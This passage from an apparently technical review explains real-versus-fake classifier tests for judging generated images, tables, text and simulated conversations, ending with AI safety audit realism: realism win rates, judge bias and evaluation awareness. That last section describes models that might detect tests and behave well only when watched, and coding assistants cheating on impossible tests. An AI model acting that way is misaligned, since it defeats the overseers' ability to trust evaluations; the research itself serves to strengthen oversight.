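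Format distorts some scores less than this. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, re-encoded 1,500 GenImage pictures at the same JPEG quality and recomputed training-free detection scores. The AUC changed by no more than about 0.01. These scores are not trained on labelled images, so they cannot learn that fakes are PNG files, as the classifier in the real-versus-fake test can. However, one score had seemed to improve when the images were compressed, and half of that improvement disappeared after re-encoding.

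Differences in rounding can also reveal which images are synthetic. Generators compute brightness values with many decimals, but image files store whole numbers. Rafi and colleagues therefore rounded all their images in the same way before training. They call the decimals "ghost signals" because saved files don't contain them. The same principle applies to tables. If the hospital rounds synthetic blood pressures before publishing them, the classifier should see the rounded values. If it publishes the decimals, they are a fault of the synthetic data and the classifier should see them.

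Comparing two samples of real data does not reveal traces of how the data were collected. Rafi and colleagues ran this negative control and got about 50% accuracy, which rules out a faulty split. But two halves of one archive share a file format, so the control would give 50% even if every fake had a different format. An evaluator can check for such traces by passing real records through the software that exports the generated ones and testing them against the reference data. Any score above chance then comes from the software or the choice of records.

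Even so, evaluators can only remove the differences they think of. *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) observes that detectors can still pick up unknown shortcuts after researchers remove the known ones.

### Reference data that the generator never learned from

A score also depends on which real data the evaluator chooses. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, a large collection of images from the web, but GenImage compares its output with ImageNet. GenImage uses ImageNet's category names as prompts to make the subjects more similar, but Grommelt and colleagues warn that a detector may still learn the difference in style between LAION and ImageNet.

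Rafi and colleagues' results suggest how large such a mismatch can be. When they reduced each image to a single pixel, a classifier still separated the GenImage fakes from ImageNet photographs with 59–69% accuracy. For three generators whose images were compared with the face photographs they were trained on, accuracy was 53–57%. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the mismatch may not explain the whole gap. But a single pixel holds little more than an image's overall colour, which could easily differ from the photographs' just because a generator drew the same objects in a different light.

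The age of the reference data can matter too. *Deepfakes* (2025) finds that most of the real images in detection benchmarks come from datasets published ten to fifteen years ago, and that those datasets contain only JPEG files. A generator that draws present-day phones and cars correctly would fail the test against this data.

Comparing a generator's images with a dataset it was not trained on is legitimate if the evaluator wants the generator to match that dataset. For example, someone who plans to replace ImageNet photographs with generated ones should compare the two, whatever the generator was trained on. The result then depends on the prompts and the reference data as well as the generator, so it is a poor basis for ranking generators trained on different data.

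If the evaluator has the generator's training data, a real-versus-real test can measure how much that data differs from the reference data. Suppose the hospital's generator learned from the records of one site and the reference records come from another. If a classifier separates the real records of the two sites with an accuracy of 0.62, even a generator that matched its own site perfectly would score about 0.62. A score of 0.64 would then be weak evidence against the generator.

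### A short protocol

1. Set the reference data aside at random before training the generator, and keep related records on the same side of every split.
2. Remove identifiers, and give real and generated samples the same format, size, rounding and compression history. Process both as the eventual users will receive them.
3. Test real data against real data, once with a random split of the reference data and once with exported training records in place of the generated ones. Look for a fault in the split if the first score is above chance, and for a difference in processing or source if only the second is.
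4. Choose the classifier on validation data and score it once on the held-out data. If the scores influenced the choice of generator, score the chosen one again on reference records that nobody has used.
5. Repeat the test with the generator's training data as the reference, and investigate if the score is clearly closer to chance than on unseen data.
6. Generate a much larger sample and count exact repeats. Then compare the distances from generated and fresh real records to the nearest training record, both overall and within clusters.
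7. Report where the reference data came from, whether the generator learned from the same source, and what processing each sample went through.

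## Images: what the classifier is allowed to see

An evaluator who follows this protocol can attribute a high score to the generator, but still does not know whether the difference the classifier found matters. That depends on the fourth premise, that we want realistic samples to have the same distribution as real ones. This premise is hardest to defend for images, because people and classifiers often disagree about them. For example, the photographs with 64 even-valued pixels look perfect to people, but a classifier can identify every one.

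"These images are realistic" can mean three different things:

- **People cannot tell them from photographs.** Researchers measure this with the human error rate, the share of wrong verdicts when people label images as real or fake. Guessing gives 50%.
- **No classifier can tell them from photographs using the raw pixels.** This is the real-versus-fake test in its plain form.
- **No classifier can tell them from photographs in a chosen *representation*.** The evaluator first converts every image into something simpler, such as a thumbnail, an outline, or the *features* that a pretrained network computes from it, and trains the classifier on that.

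The test is strictest when the classifier sees the full pixels. Any thumbnail classifier can be applied to full images by shrinking them first, so the best possible accuracy on thumbnails cannot exceed the best possible accuracy on pixels. People also judge from the pixels, so if a generator matched the real distribution exactly, neither a person nor a classifier using any representation could tell its images from real ones better than chance. A generator that passes on thumbnails may still fail in every other representation.

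How often people are fooled depends on the images and on the people. *AI-Generated Images* (2026) cites a study in which people classified only 61% of images correctly. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes a web experiment in which participants judged one face at a time, with fakes from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. For portraits from the same two generators, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports human accuracy of 80.4% on ChatGPT-4o's images, 88.9% on Imagen 3's and 85.7% on real photographs. Observers often failed to spot faces from earlier GANs. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* suggests that people learn new cues as they see more generated images, so a generator may fool fewer people over time even if it doesn't change.

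### Checkerboards

In 2016, Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained many versions of DCGAN, an early GAN for images, on photographs of bedrooms and of faces. The versions differed in the sizes of their two networks and in training time, from 1 to 200 passes through the data, and some produced much better pictures than others. On raw pixels, every test told real pictures from fake ones almost perfectly for every version, however good the fakes looked. The fakes all contained a faint checkerboard pattern, which networks of this kind tend to leave because they build a picture by enlarging a small grid in steps.

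To fix this, Lopez-Paz and Oquab ran every image, real and fake, through ResNet-34, a network already trained to recognise objects in the ImageNet photographs, and applied the tests to its features. They called this a "natural discriminator", since it would respond to the ordinary contents of photographs, such as edges. The scores now separated good versions from poor ones. Lopez-Paz and Oquab thought the rankings could help developers decide when to stop training and which version to keep, though they admitted the rankings were hard to check objectively.

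They also suggested ranking generators more finely when the classifier scores perfectly against all of them, either by limiting the classifier's flexibility or by using the area under its training curve. Under the second method, a generator ranks higher if the classifier takes longer to learn to recognise its fakes.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models produce far better pictures than DCGAN did. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested several such models with three standard image classifiers (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S).

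The negative control compared two samples from the same generator, and the classifiers scored between 50.1% and 50.8%. All six scores were slightly above 50%, so in this setup a score half a point above chance is not evidence that a classifier can tell real images from generated ones. The control included no real photographs, so it does not test whether the way they were handled affected the results.

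The scores against real images were far above that level. On ImageNet photographs at 256 by 256 pixels, the three classifiers separated the output of the diffusion model U-ViT-H/2 from real images with 98.1% to 99.95% accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained on all 1.28 million ImageNet training images and an equal number of fakes reached 100%. The classifier still reached 99.8% when given only the central 16 by 16 pixels of each image. Accuracy also stayed high when You and colleagues filtered the images to keep only coarse or only fine detail, except where the filter left only the broadest variations in brightness. The GAN StyleGAN-XL did no better than the diffusion models, although it is trained to fool a classifier.

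Their most instructive results come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. They compared it with the output of two diffusion models, EDM and U-ViT, and varied what the classifier knew beforehand:

| Classifier | Accuracy against EDM | Accuracy against U-ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on pixels | 53–56% | 53–57% |
| Linear classifier on fixed features from a pretrained network | 65–68% | 72–73% |
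| Network pretrained on ImageNet, then trained further on real against fake | 89–98% | 98–99.96% |

EDM's images can nearly always be distinguished from real ones, with a total variation distance of about 0.97 for the best classifier in the bottom row. An evaluator who had tried only the classifiers in the top row might have reported that the images were nearly indistinguishable. No fixed representation can contain more information than the pixels, so the classifiers trained from scratch did worse than the linear ones only because they were far from the best possible.

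Pretrained features have two opposite uses in this test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab kept them fixed to filter out a difference they considered irrelevant. You et al. started from pretrained features and adjusted them during training, which made the classifier stronger. The phrase "used pretrained features" could describe either method.

You et al. also ran a small user study. Nineteen graduate students with machine learning experience judged 32 pairs of images in each of three tasks, on large high-resolution screens, and could zoom in. The classifiers were far better than the students at picking the real image from a pair. The students were close to guessing when they had to tell apart the outputs of two similarly rated diffusion models, DiT-XL/2 and U-ViT-H/2, while the classifiers scored 86% to 99.7%.

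The third task compared the smallest and largest versions of one model family, EDM2, and asked which image was of higher quality. Classifier accuracy was much lower here, at 57%, 60% and 75%, and the participants did about as well. You et al. see this as a limitation of classifiers. Two models with the same architecture and training method seem to leave similar traces in their images, so a classifier that relies on those traces will have trouble telling them apart even if one makes better images. The score therefore depends on how a generator was built at least as much as on visual quality.

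### Shrinking, blurring and tracing

If checkerboards and similar traces were the only faults, removing fine detail from all images should reduce a classifier's accuracy to chance. Rafi and colleagues tried this on four sets of real images. They generated fakes of MNIST's handwritten digits with ACGAN and of CelebA's celebrity faces with DCGAN. For FFHQ, a set of 70,000 portraits, they used the GAN StyleGAN2, the diffusion model LDM, and VD VAE, which learns to compress images and to decode new ones. The fourth set was the GenImage benchmark, which also supplied fakes from Midjourney, Wukong and two versions of Stable Diffusion.

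They applied each operation, such as blurring, to real and fake images alike, then trained classifiers from scratch for that operation. They used three architectures on the digits and on each set of faces, and one on GenImage.

As a positive control on the digits, they also trained a classifier to tell real MNIST images from copies with tiny changes. The changes were a very slight blur, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1, a reduction from 256 brightness levels to 64, and small alterations to a few pixels. The classifier scored above 90% on each, so a small network can evidently detect differences that no person would notice. After rounding to whole brightness levels, noise that weak would change only about six of a digit's 784 pixels, by one level each.

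For the portraits, the table gives the accuracy of the best of the three classifiers. The full images measure 256 by 256 pixels.

| What the classifier received | StyleGAN2 | VD VAE | LDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunk to 64×64 | 99.8% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| Shrunk to 16×16 | 86.2% | 91.9% | 73.7% |
| Shrunk to 4×4 | 58.4% | 69.3% | 58.1% |
| Shrunk to 1×1 | 52.6% | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| Central 4×4 pixels of the full image | 96.3% | 85.9% | 82.5% |
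| Blur with a radius (σ) of 40 pixels | 63.0% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Edge map | 91.7% | 95.0% | 99.8% |
| Mask (each pixel labelled hair, nose, skin and so on) | 76.1% | 70.3% | 67.8% |
| Positions of 68 facial landmarks | 78.3% | 76.5% | 75.0% |

A classifier detects StyleGAN2 portraits far more often from a 4 by 4 patch cut from the centre (96.3%) than from the whole image shrunk to 4 by 4 (58.4%), though both inputs contain sixteen pixels. Fine texture is therefore still the most obvious fault. But other faults remain detectable, since a classifier identifies most generated faces even at 16 by 16, a resolution too coarse to show a checkerboard pattern.

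The other datasets gave similar results. A classifier recognised about 90% of CelebA images at 4 by 4 pixels. On GenImage it scored 69% to 81% at that size, though mismatched reference data may explain part of this. Rafi and colleagues conclude that it is very hard to find any meaningful aspect of a fake image that matches the real distribution. Their classifiers fell to between 50% and 55% only when almost nothing of the picture was left.

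### How far to trust these numbers

Rafi and colleagues treat 50% to 55% accuracy as chance. They scored the portrait classifiers on 28,000 test images, which gives a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. The 52.6% accuracy on StyleGAN2 portraits reduced to a single pixel is therefore almost nine standard errors above 50%, too far for ordinary luck to explain, so the average colours of real and generated portraits do differ. The difference is small, since 52.6% implies a total variation distance of only about 0.05 or a little more. "Close to chance" is a fair description of its size, but the images are not statistically indistinguishable.

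The researchers chose the best of three classifiers by accuracy on the test images, which favours classifiers that scored well by luck. With this many images the effect is small. If all three were guessing, the best score would average about 50.25%. On StyleGAN2's single-pixel portraits, the three classifiers scored 52.6%, 52.5% and 51.3%.

More seriously, weak classifiers would make the fakes look better than they are. On StyleGAN2's portraits at 16 by 16 pixels, the ResNet scored 67.2%, the DenseNet 77.6% and the vision transformer, a much larger network, 86.2%. Given this spread, a fourth classifier might well have scored even higher.

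In a similar result on CelebA, one network scored 91.7% on faces blurred with a radius of 10 pixels and 96.2% with a radius of 30. More blurring removes information, so it cannot raise the best possible accuracy, apart from effects at the borders. The network must have missed differences in the sharper images that would have raised its accuracy by several points.

Training settings also affected accuracy. On small crops of eyes, noses and other parts of the face, the vision transformer at first scored only 63% to 72%, while the other networks were mostly near 99%. After Rafi and colleagues changed its settings, it scored above 98% on the parts they reported.

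The accuracies in the table are therefore lower bounds, and the ones near 50% are the least certain. The positive control showed that classifiers can find uniform changes to full-size digits, which is weak evidence that they can find faint irregularities in a face of sixteen pixels. Rafi and colleagues also did not start from pretrained networks, which made a large difference on CIFAR-10.

The claim that the faults extend to the layout of a face also needs some care. An edge map has the same resolution as the original and may preserve traces of its texture. The masks and landmarks come from other neural networks that process the full image. An invisible pattern in the skin could shift their output slightly, and a classifier could learn to recognise the shift. The shrunken and blurred portraits are better evidence because they don't involve a second network.

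Finally, the generators are old. StyleGAN2 dates from 2020, VD VAE from 2021 and LDM from 2022, and Rafi and colleagues trained the DCGAN for only ten passes through the data. Their remark that no generative model can yet pass the test on full images is broader than their experiments support. You and colleagues add stronger diffusion models, but none from after 2024. The results are good evidence about those generators but only suggestive about current ones. Rafi and colleagues also note that they did not test complex scenes such as traffic, and that ranking generators by how much one must remove from the images before they pass would take much more computing than the usual scores.

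### Which differences should count?

Many researchers would reply that a test isn't measuring realism if it fails every generator, good or bad, for traces nobody can see. Some of the best support for this view comes from Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* They trained a separate classifier for each of 40 combinations of generator and dataset. The classifiers for portraits caught 99.5% of the fakes from the generator they had trained on, but only 0.03% of those from other portrait generators. Classifiers that had learned what makes a face look unnatural should have caught many of the others too, but each of these had learned one generator's signature instead. The pattern was weaker on other datasets, and classifiers trained on the generators that people found most convincing were better at catching fakes from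 other generators.

Ristori and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone is not enough to assess realism. Their own score adds a measure of how strongly individual pixels influenced the classifier. The correlation between this score and the human error rate ranged from −0.69 to −0.96 on four datasets, where a perfect score would have a correlation of −1. These correlations are rough estimates because each dataset had only 7 to 13 generators.

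The other remedy is to follow Lopez-Paz and Oquab and compare images through pretrained features, but the choice of features determines in advance which faults count. A network trained to recognise objects learns to ignore slight errors in texture and shape because they don't change what the object is, yet those errors distinguish many fakes from real images. Ristori and colleagues mention Inception, an older network trained on ImageNet. ImageNet has no category for people or faces, and on portraits Inception's features often emphasise the area around the face.

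The choice of network can even reverse a ranking. Ristori and colleagues computed the same distance between real and generated images in the features of three networks, and correlated it with the human error rate. A useful distance should be large where people make few errors, so the correlation should be negative. On ImageNet it was −0.76 with DINOv2, but +0.37 with Inception and +0.52 with SimCLRv2. On portraits, Inception did best of the three, at −0.61.

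A generator can also improve in one representation without looking better:

- Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, trained a generator directly on the Fréchet inception distance, a standard score computed from Inception's features. It reached 0.72, where lower is better, while real photographs held back from training score 1.68. They note that the images of leading generators remain clearly distinguishable from real ones even when they beat real photographs on this score.
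- Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, added a single noise pattern to every generated image, which they had optimised for the same score. The noise was plainly visible, and the score improved from 3.31 to 2.56.
- Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, used DINOv2, a more modern network, and trained a generator until its distance from real images fell from 1.81 to 1.01, on a scale where real photographs score 1. A lizard became hard to tell from a photograph, but a typewriter still had an implausible arrangement of keys.

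These are distances, not classifier scores. A classifier trained on the same features might have found differences that the distances miss, but it could not have found anything that the features leave out. Feng and colleagues recommend using many networks at once, which reduces the chance that all of them leave out the same information but does not eliminate it.

Differences that people cannot see may also matter to other users of the images. When You and colleagues replaced a growing share of CIFAR-10's real photographs with EDM's images and trained an ordinary object classifier on the mixture, its accuracy fell steadily. In a related experiment with very few labelled images, replacing the real photographs raised the error rate from 4.90% to 5.94%, whereas adding the generated images to the real ones lowered it to 4.68%. Images that look right can therefore be a poor substitute for real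 data, although the experiment does not show that the invisible differences were the cause, since the generated images may also have been less varied.

A study of battery electrodes supports both sides. An electrode is a mixture of materials, and its conductivity depends on whether one of them forms connected paths through its depth. Three-dimensional scans are expensive, so engineers often reconstruct the structure from flat images and check that it reproduces certain statistics, such as the share of each material and the density of boundaries. In *Matching two-dimensional statistics does not certify three-dimensional transport in battery electrodes*, Raissi and Upadhyay (2026) searched for structures that match these statistics within measurement error but conduct as badly as possible, and found some that conduct 10 to 88 times less than the real electrode. A classifier trained on flat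 sections still identified the ones they tested with 95% to 99% accuracy.

The same classifier also rejected two generators that work fairly well, SliceGAN and a geometric method that builds structures from random shapes. It separated their output from real sections with about 100% accuracy, although their predicted conductivities were only 18% and 4% too low, respectively. When Raissi and Upadhyay coarsened the images by a factor of four, accuracy fell to 67% for SliceGAN but stayed at 96% for the geometric method, which had the more accurate conductivity.

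Representations are most useful when the purpose is narrow and known. Someone generating pictures for people to look at can reasonably ignore a checkerboard nobody can see, provided they choose the representation before seeing the scores and also report the pixel result. If the purpose is unknown, or the claim is that generated images are indistinguishable from real ones, there is no principled way to leave anything out, so the pixel test is the right one, even if its results are discouraging. When a single property matters, as conductivity does to the battery engineer, it is better to measure it directly. Raissi and Upadhyay suggest adding a measured cell resistance or a small three-dimensional scan, and using the classifier to catch faults nobody thought to measure.

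## Text and simulated conversations: people and language models as judges

Evaluators of text also have to decide which differences should count, and they have more kinds of judge to choose from. They can train a classifier, ask people, or ask a large language model which samples are real. These judges often disagree about the same text, mainly because only the classifier is trained on labelled examples of real and generated text.

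### A trained detector and a panel of readers

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) ran the real-versus-fake test on social media replies. They sampled 5,000 replies by 250 X users, 9,840 replies by 492 users of Reddit's politics forum, and 1,180 replies from 59 clusters of similar Bluesky accounts. Nine open-weight language models, eight with 4 to 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, then wrote one-sentence replies imitating those users. For each model, the researchers trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model that is easily adapted to classifying text, to distinguish the generated replies from an equal number of human ones. They averaged its held-out accuracy over three runs.

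BERT's accuracy was at least 85% when the models had only a written description of each user. To calibrate the models, the researchers added ten of the user's own replies to the prompt, which lowered the accuracy by about 2 to 6 points. Adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Fine-tuning on the platform's data helped some models and made others easier to detect. Finally, each model wrote 20 candidate replies per post, and the researchers kept the one that a random forest was most likely to mistake for human. This usually lowered BERT's accuracy by another 5 to 10 points. BERT still classified 70–80% of the messages correctly, which implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.4.

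The random forest used countable features, so it also showed which ones distinguished the models' text from human text. Before calibration, toxicity mattered on all three platforms, hashtags and emoji mattered on X, and length mattered on Reddit and Bluesky. After calibration, average word length became the strongest cue on every platform, and toxicity remained important on X and Reddit. Some of the detector's success may come from the prompt, which asked for one sentence, while the human writers had no such limit.

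Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) used people as judges in *The Collective Turing Test*. They took discussions from Reddit and had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B replace the human comments with new ones, keeping the number of comments, the pattern of who answered whom, and roughly the number of words per comment. Participants saw both versions side by side and tried to pick the human one. Across 1,205 judgments, the 203 participants were right 61% of the time overall, 66% against GPT-4o and 56% against Llama. Longer discussions were not reliably easier to judge.

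A participant who guesses between two discussions is wrong half the time, so the 39% error rate is better compared with 50%. With 1,205 judgments, the standard error is 1.4 points, so the readers were clearly better than chance. Bouleimen and colleagues point out that 39% exceeds the 30% error rate traditionally associated with passing the Turing test.

The two studies are compatible. BERT trained on thousands of labelled messages from the model it was judging, so it could learn that the model's words are slightly longer on average. A participant saw six pairs and had only a general idea of how a chatbot writes. Bouleimen and colleagues also matched length and structure, which removed cues that a detector could have used. Their result shows that a casual reader would often accept the discussions as real, while Pagan and colleagues found that the distributions of short replies differ. Different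 models wrote the texts in the two studies, so the gap between 61% and 70–80% does not measure the difference between people and classifiers.

### Three judges on the same conversations

A cleaner comparison comes from a telecommunications company. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, fine-tuned small language models on 87,677 real technical support chats, then had each model write whole new conversations, playing both the customer and the support agent. GPT-4o-mini wrote some too, without fine-tuning. Three judges assessed the results:

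- mmBERT, a multilingual relative of BERT, trained separately for each generator to tell its conversations from real ones
- 16 volunteers, who compared two conversations at a time without knowing where they came from and cast 333 votes, which the researchers converted into Elo ratings like those of chess players
- GPT-4o-mini, which rated how coherent each customer was

| Who wrote the conversations | mmBERT: accuracy | People: Elo rating for realism | GPT-4o-mini: customer coherence |
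|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers and agents | – | 1111 | 4.52 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.977 | 1103 | 4.82 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.998 | 992 | 4.77 |
| Gemma 3, 0.27 billion | 0.986 | 947 | 4.43 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.000 | 845 | 4.98 |

An Elo gap of 8 points predicts that readers would pick the real conversation over Qwen's about 51% of the time, yet the classifier identified the source of nearly 98% of the conversations. The 51% estimate is imprecise, but no plausible error would bring it near 98%. If the votes were spread evenly, only about 33 compared Qwen directly with real conversations, which gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

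A logistic regression that counted words and short phrases scored 0.975 on Qwen's conversations, so the classifier's advantage did not depend on subtle reading. It still scored 0.961 after another language model translated every conversation into polite English, which should remove most slang and spelling mistakes. The score also depended on how much text the classifier had. When Qwen wrote only single customer turns inside real conversations, mmBERT's accuracy fell to 0.779. Small differences add up over a conversation of 20 turns, and in the full conversations Qwen also wrote the agent's side.

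When asked to rate conversations for coherence, GPT-4o-mini gave its highest rating to its own, which volunteers found the least realistic. These ratings don't necessarily conflict, because real customers are not always coherent. The volunteers also rated GPT-4o-mini's simulated customers much higher for coherence than for realism. A language model's rating of quality is therefore a poor substitute for a judgment of realism, even if the rating itself is sound.

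### Why single responses hide a lack of variety

Veyret and colleagues suggest that each simulated conversation can seem plausible even if the whole set does not represent real conversations. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, explain how this happens. If a judge goes by how human each response seems, the best way to fool the judge is to produce the most human-seeming response every time. Real people vary, so most of their responses will seem less typical, and the judge will prefer the simulated one.

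For example, suppose the hospital tests a chat assistant on simulated patients. One real patient in five opens with "Hello, I have a question about my appointment", and the others open differently, with typos, complaints or half a sentence. The generator always opens with the common greeting, which the judge rates as more human than any other opening. When the judge compares a simulated opening with a random real one, the two differ in 80% of cases, and the judge picks the simulated one as human. In the other 20% they are identical, and the judge guesses. The judge therefore takes the simulated patient for the real one 90% of the time.

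A classifier trained on both sets of openings would label the common greeting as generated and everything else as real. It would be right about every generated opening and 80% of the real ones. Its accuracy would therefore be 90%, and TV is 0.8. This classifier also scores one message at a time, but it can use the lack of variety because it learned from its training data how often each source produces the greeting.

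Kang and colleagues apply this argument to a well-known result in which judges took a GPT model for the human about 70% of the time. They think the judges distinguished the two quite well but attached the wrong label. Data from *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) fit this reading. The benchmark contains 557 pairs of chats from a Turing test in which a person talked to one human and one AI and then judged which was the human. The human judges were right 69% of the time against AIs with no assigned character, but only 40% of the time against AIs prompted to play an introverted student steeped in internet culture. Reversing the judges' answers in the second group would have made them right 60% of the time.

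Variety may not be the whole explanation, since the student character could also have matched what the judges expected of a stranger online. Either way, a score well below chance shows that the two sources differ.

### Realism win rate

AI safety researchers have adopted a version of this paired comparison. Developers test their models in simulated situations, for instance to see whether a coding assistant will cheat when a test is impossible to pass. Researchers often use Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model, the auditor, plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's actions. A model that can tell the simulation from real use might behave well only in the simulation, so researchers need to know how real the transcripts look.

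Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measure how realistic an audit is with the *realism win rate*. They pair the audit transcript with each transcript in a set from real use and ask a language model which of the two is more realistic. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit.

If the audit and the real transcript come from the same distribution, they are interchangeable, so a judge shown them in random order picks the audit half the time on average. This holds even for a biased judge, such as one that always prefers the shorter transcript.

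When a judge gives each transcript a score for artificiality and calls the lower one real, the AUC is the share of pairs it gets right, so

win rate = 1 − AUC

A win rate of 5% thus corresponds to an AUC of 0.95. A win rate of 70% corresponds to an AUC of 0.30, which means the judge responds to a real difference but draws the wrong conclusion from it. The target is therefore 50%, and a higher rate is a sign of judge bias rather than extra realism.

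Kissane and colleagues found such a bias by having a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compare real transcripts with one another. It tended to rank harmful requests to a chatbot as the least realistic and ordinary coding sessions as the most realistic, apparently because it associates harmful requests with tests. An audit of a routine coding task could therefore be ranked as more realistic than real harmful chats because of its topic alone.

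Their measure builds on work at the UK AI Security Institute by Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026). *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* showed models two transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. The researchers had summarised real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and replayed the same tasks in simulation. The best judge picked the simulation 62% of the time, and most scored below 50%. The real sessions all came from Sonnet 4.5, but each judge had produced the simulated sessions it saw, so a judge that found its own style more natural would have scored below chance.

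### What the audit studies found

Kissane and colleagues ran 50 audits in which a coding assistant faced an impossible test. Against the lead author's own Claude Code sessions, ordinary audits had a win rate of 4.6%. The rate rose to 32.8% when the auditor could draw on real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Apart from sampling error, these rates imply total variation distances of at least 0.70 and 0.19, respectively. In a scenario about a model facing shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even with these resources, and rewriting the scenario helped more.

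Making individual messages more realistic does not necessarily make the whole conversation more realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, a companion post, describes giving the auditor a tool that writes human-sounding messages. The win rate of the first message alone rose from 23% to 47%, but that of whole transcripts did not improve. The judge still cited harmful subject matter and overly neat storylines. The researchers also tried training a message generator and a classifier against each other, much as Kang and colleagues recommend, but the training never converged and they soon gave up.

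In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (September 2026) tried refining every message the auditor sends. The auditor drafts several candidates, a copy of the tested model criticises them, the auditor revises them, and the copy picks the one that looks most like real use. Another copy then acts as the judge.

| Tested model, also the judge | Win rate, ordinary audits | Win rate, refined audits | AUC before and after |
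|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.99, 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 0.98, 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 0.90, 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 0.86, 0.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66% | 83% | 0.34, 0.17 |

The first four rows come from 149 audit scenarios. The Haiku row comes from a variant with a different auditor and more rounds of refinement. Haiku's rate moved further from 50%, although Ahlqvist and colleagues count the rise as a gain in realism. Haiku already tended to judge the simulated transcripts as real, and refinement on its own advice produced more of what it classifies as real use. The rates in the other rows moved toward 50%, but these gains may overstate the improvement because the same model guided the refinement and scored the result. Some image generators similarly improved on a feature-based score without looking better.

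Running the tested model inside the software it uses in deployment, such as Claude Code, raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate on coding scenarios from 9% to 21% and GPT-5.5's from 0.1% to 3%.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, came closest to 50%. In their November study, the auditor took over a real coding session partway through, instead of inventing a situation from scratch, and steered it towards a test, such as a file that the model has no permission to edit. They checked realism on 90 audits, one for each combination of ten sessions, three tested models and three scenarios. A judge compared each audit with 30 other real sessions. The audits had a win rate of 42%, the original sessions 43%, and ordinary Petri audits of the same scenarios 29%.

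The original sessions served as a negative control, and this judge scored them a little under 50%. The ordinary audits were in effect a positive control, but a rather weak one, since the judge got 29% of those pairs wrong. Sonnet 4.6 got only 10% wrong in the September study, although that study used different audits and real transcripts. Each continuation audit also begins with real material, and the auditor adds at most three exchanges, so much of what the judge read was genuine.

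### How uncertain is a win rate from 90 audits?

If each of the 90 audits gave one independent yes-or-no verdict, the standard error would be 0.5/√90, or 5.3 points. Comparing every audit with 30 sessions averages out some of this noise, and Lim and Neo report a standard error of 1.8 points for the 90 ordinary audits.

The 90 continuation audits are not independent, because nine came from each session. About 92% of the variance in their win rates lies between sessions, so nine audits from one session provide little more information than one. The usual correction for clustered data multiplies the variance by 1 + (9 − 1) × 0.92, or about 8.4. The 90 audits then provide about as much information as 11 independent ones, and the standard error is 2.9 times as large. It rises from 5.3 points to about 15, or from 1.8 points to about 5 if the continuation audits vary as much as the ordinary ones.

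The comparison between the audits and their source sessions is much more precise, because Lim and Neo subtract each session's own win rate, which cancels most of the variation between sessions. The difference is −1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −4.0 to +1.5, so the continuations look about as real to this judge as the sessions they extend. But the 42% could easily have been several points higher or lower with ten other sessions.

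### Untrained judges and the tested model's own suspicions

A near-chance result from an untrained judge is only weak evidence that two sets of transcripts match. Hager and colleagues gave the same 557 pairs to many judges, and their accuracy varied enormously:

| Judge | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text | 89% |
| DistilBERT, trained on labelled pairs from the benchmark | 78% |
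| Claude Opus 4.6, untrained | 78% |
| People in the original test | 55% |
| GPT-5.4-mini at low reasoning effort, untrained | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, untrained | 40% |

An evaluator who had used only GPT-5.4-mini as a judge would have concluded that the AI chats were indistinguishable from human ones. A weak classifier can mislead in the same way, but the evaluator cannot fix a weak language-model judge by adding training data. The best language models did as well as the trained DistilBERT, so an untrained judge is not always weak. However, these models were released after the chatbots they judged, and Hager and colleagues suggest that their training data may have included those chatbots' output.

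An untrained judge suits a safety audit because the audit is meant to show how a model behaves when it cannot detect that it is being tested. A specially trained classifier might detect a difference that the tested model would miss. The tested model is therefore the right judge for this purpose, as in Ahlqvist and colleagues' design, and another model's score is less relevant.

Researchers also count how often the tested model writes, unprompted, that it may be in a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat this rate as a lower bound on the model's awareness, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. They think the prompted comparison is probably closer to an upper bound, because the model is told that one transcript is a test and sees a real one beside it.

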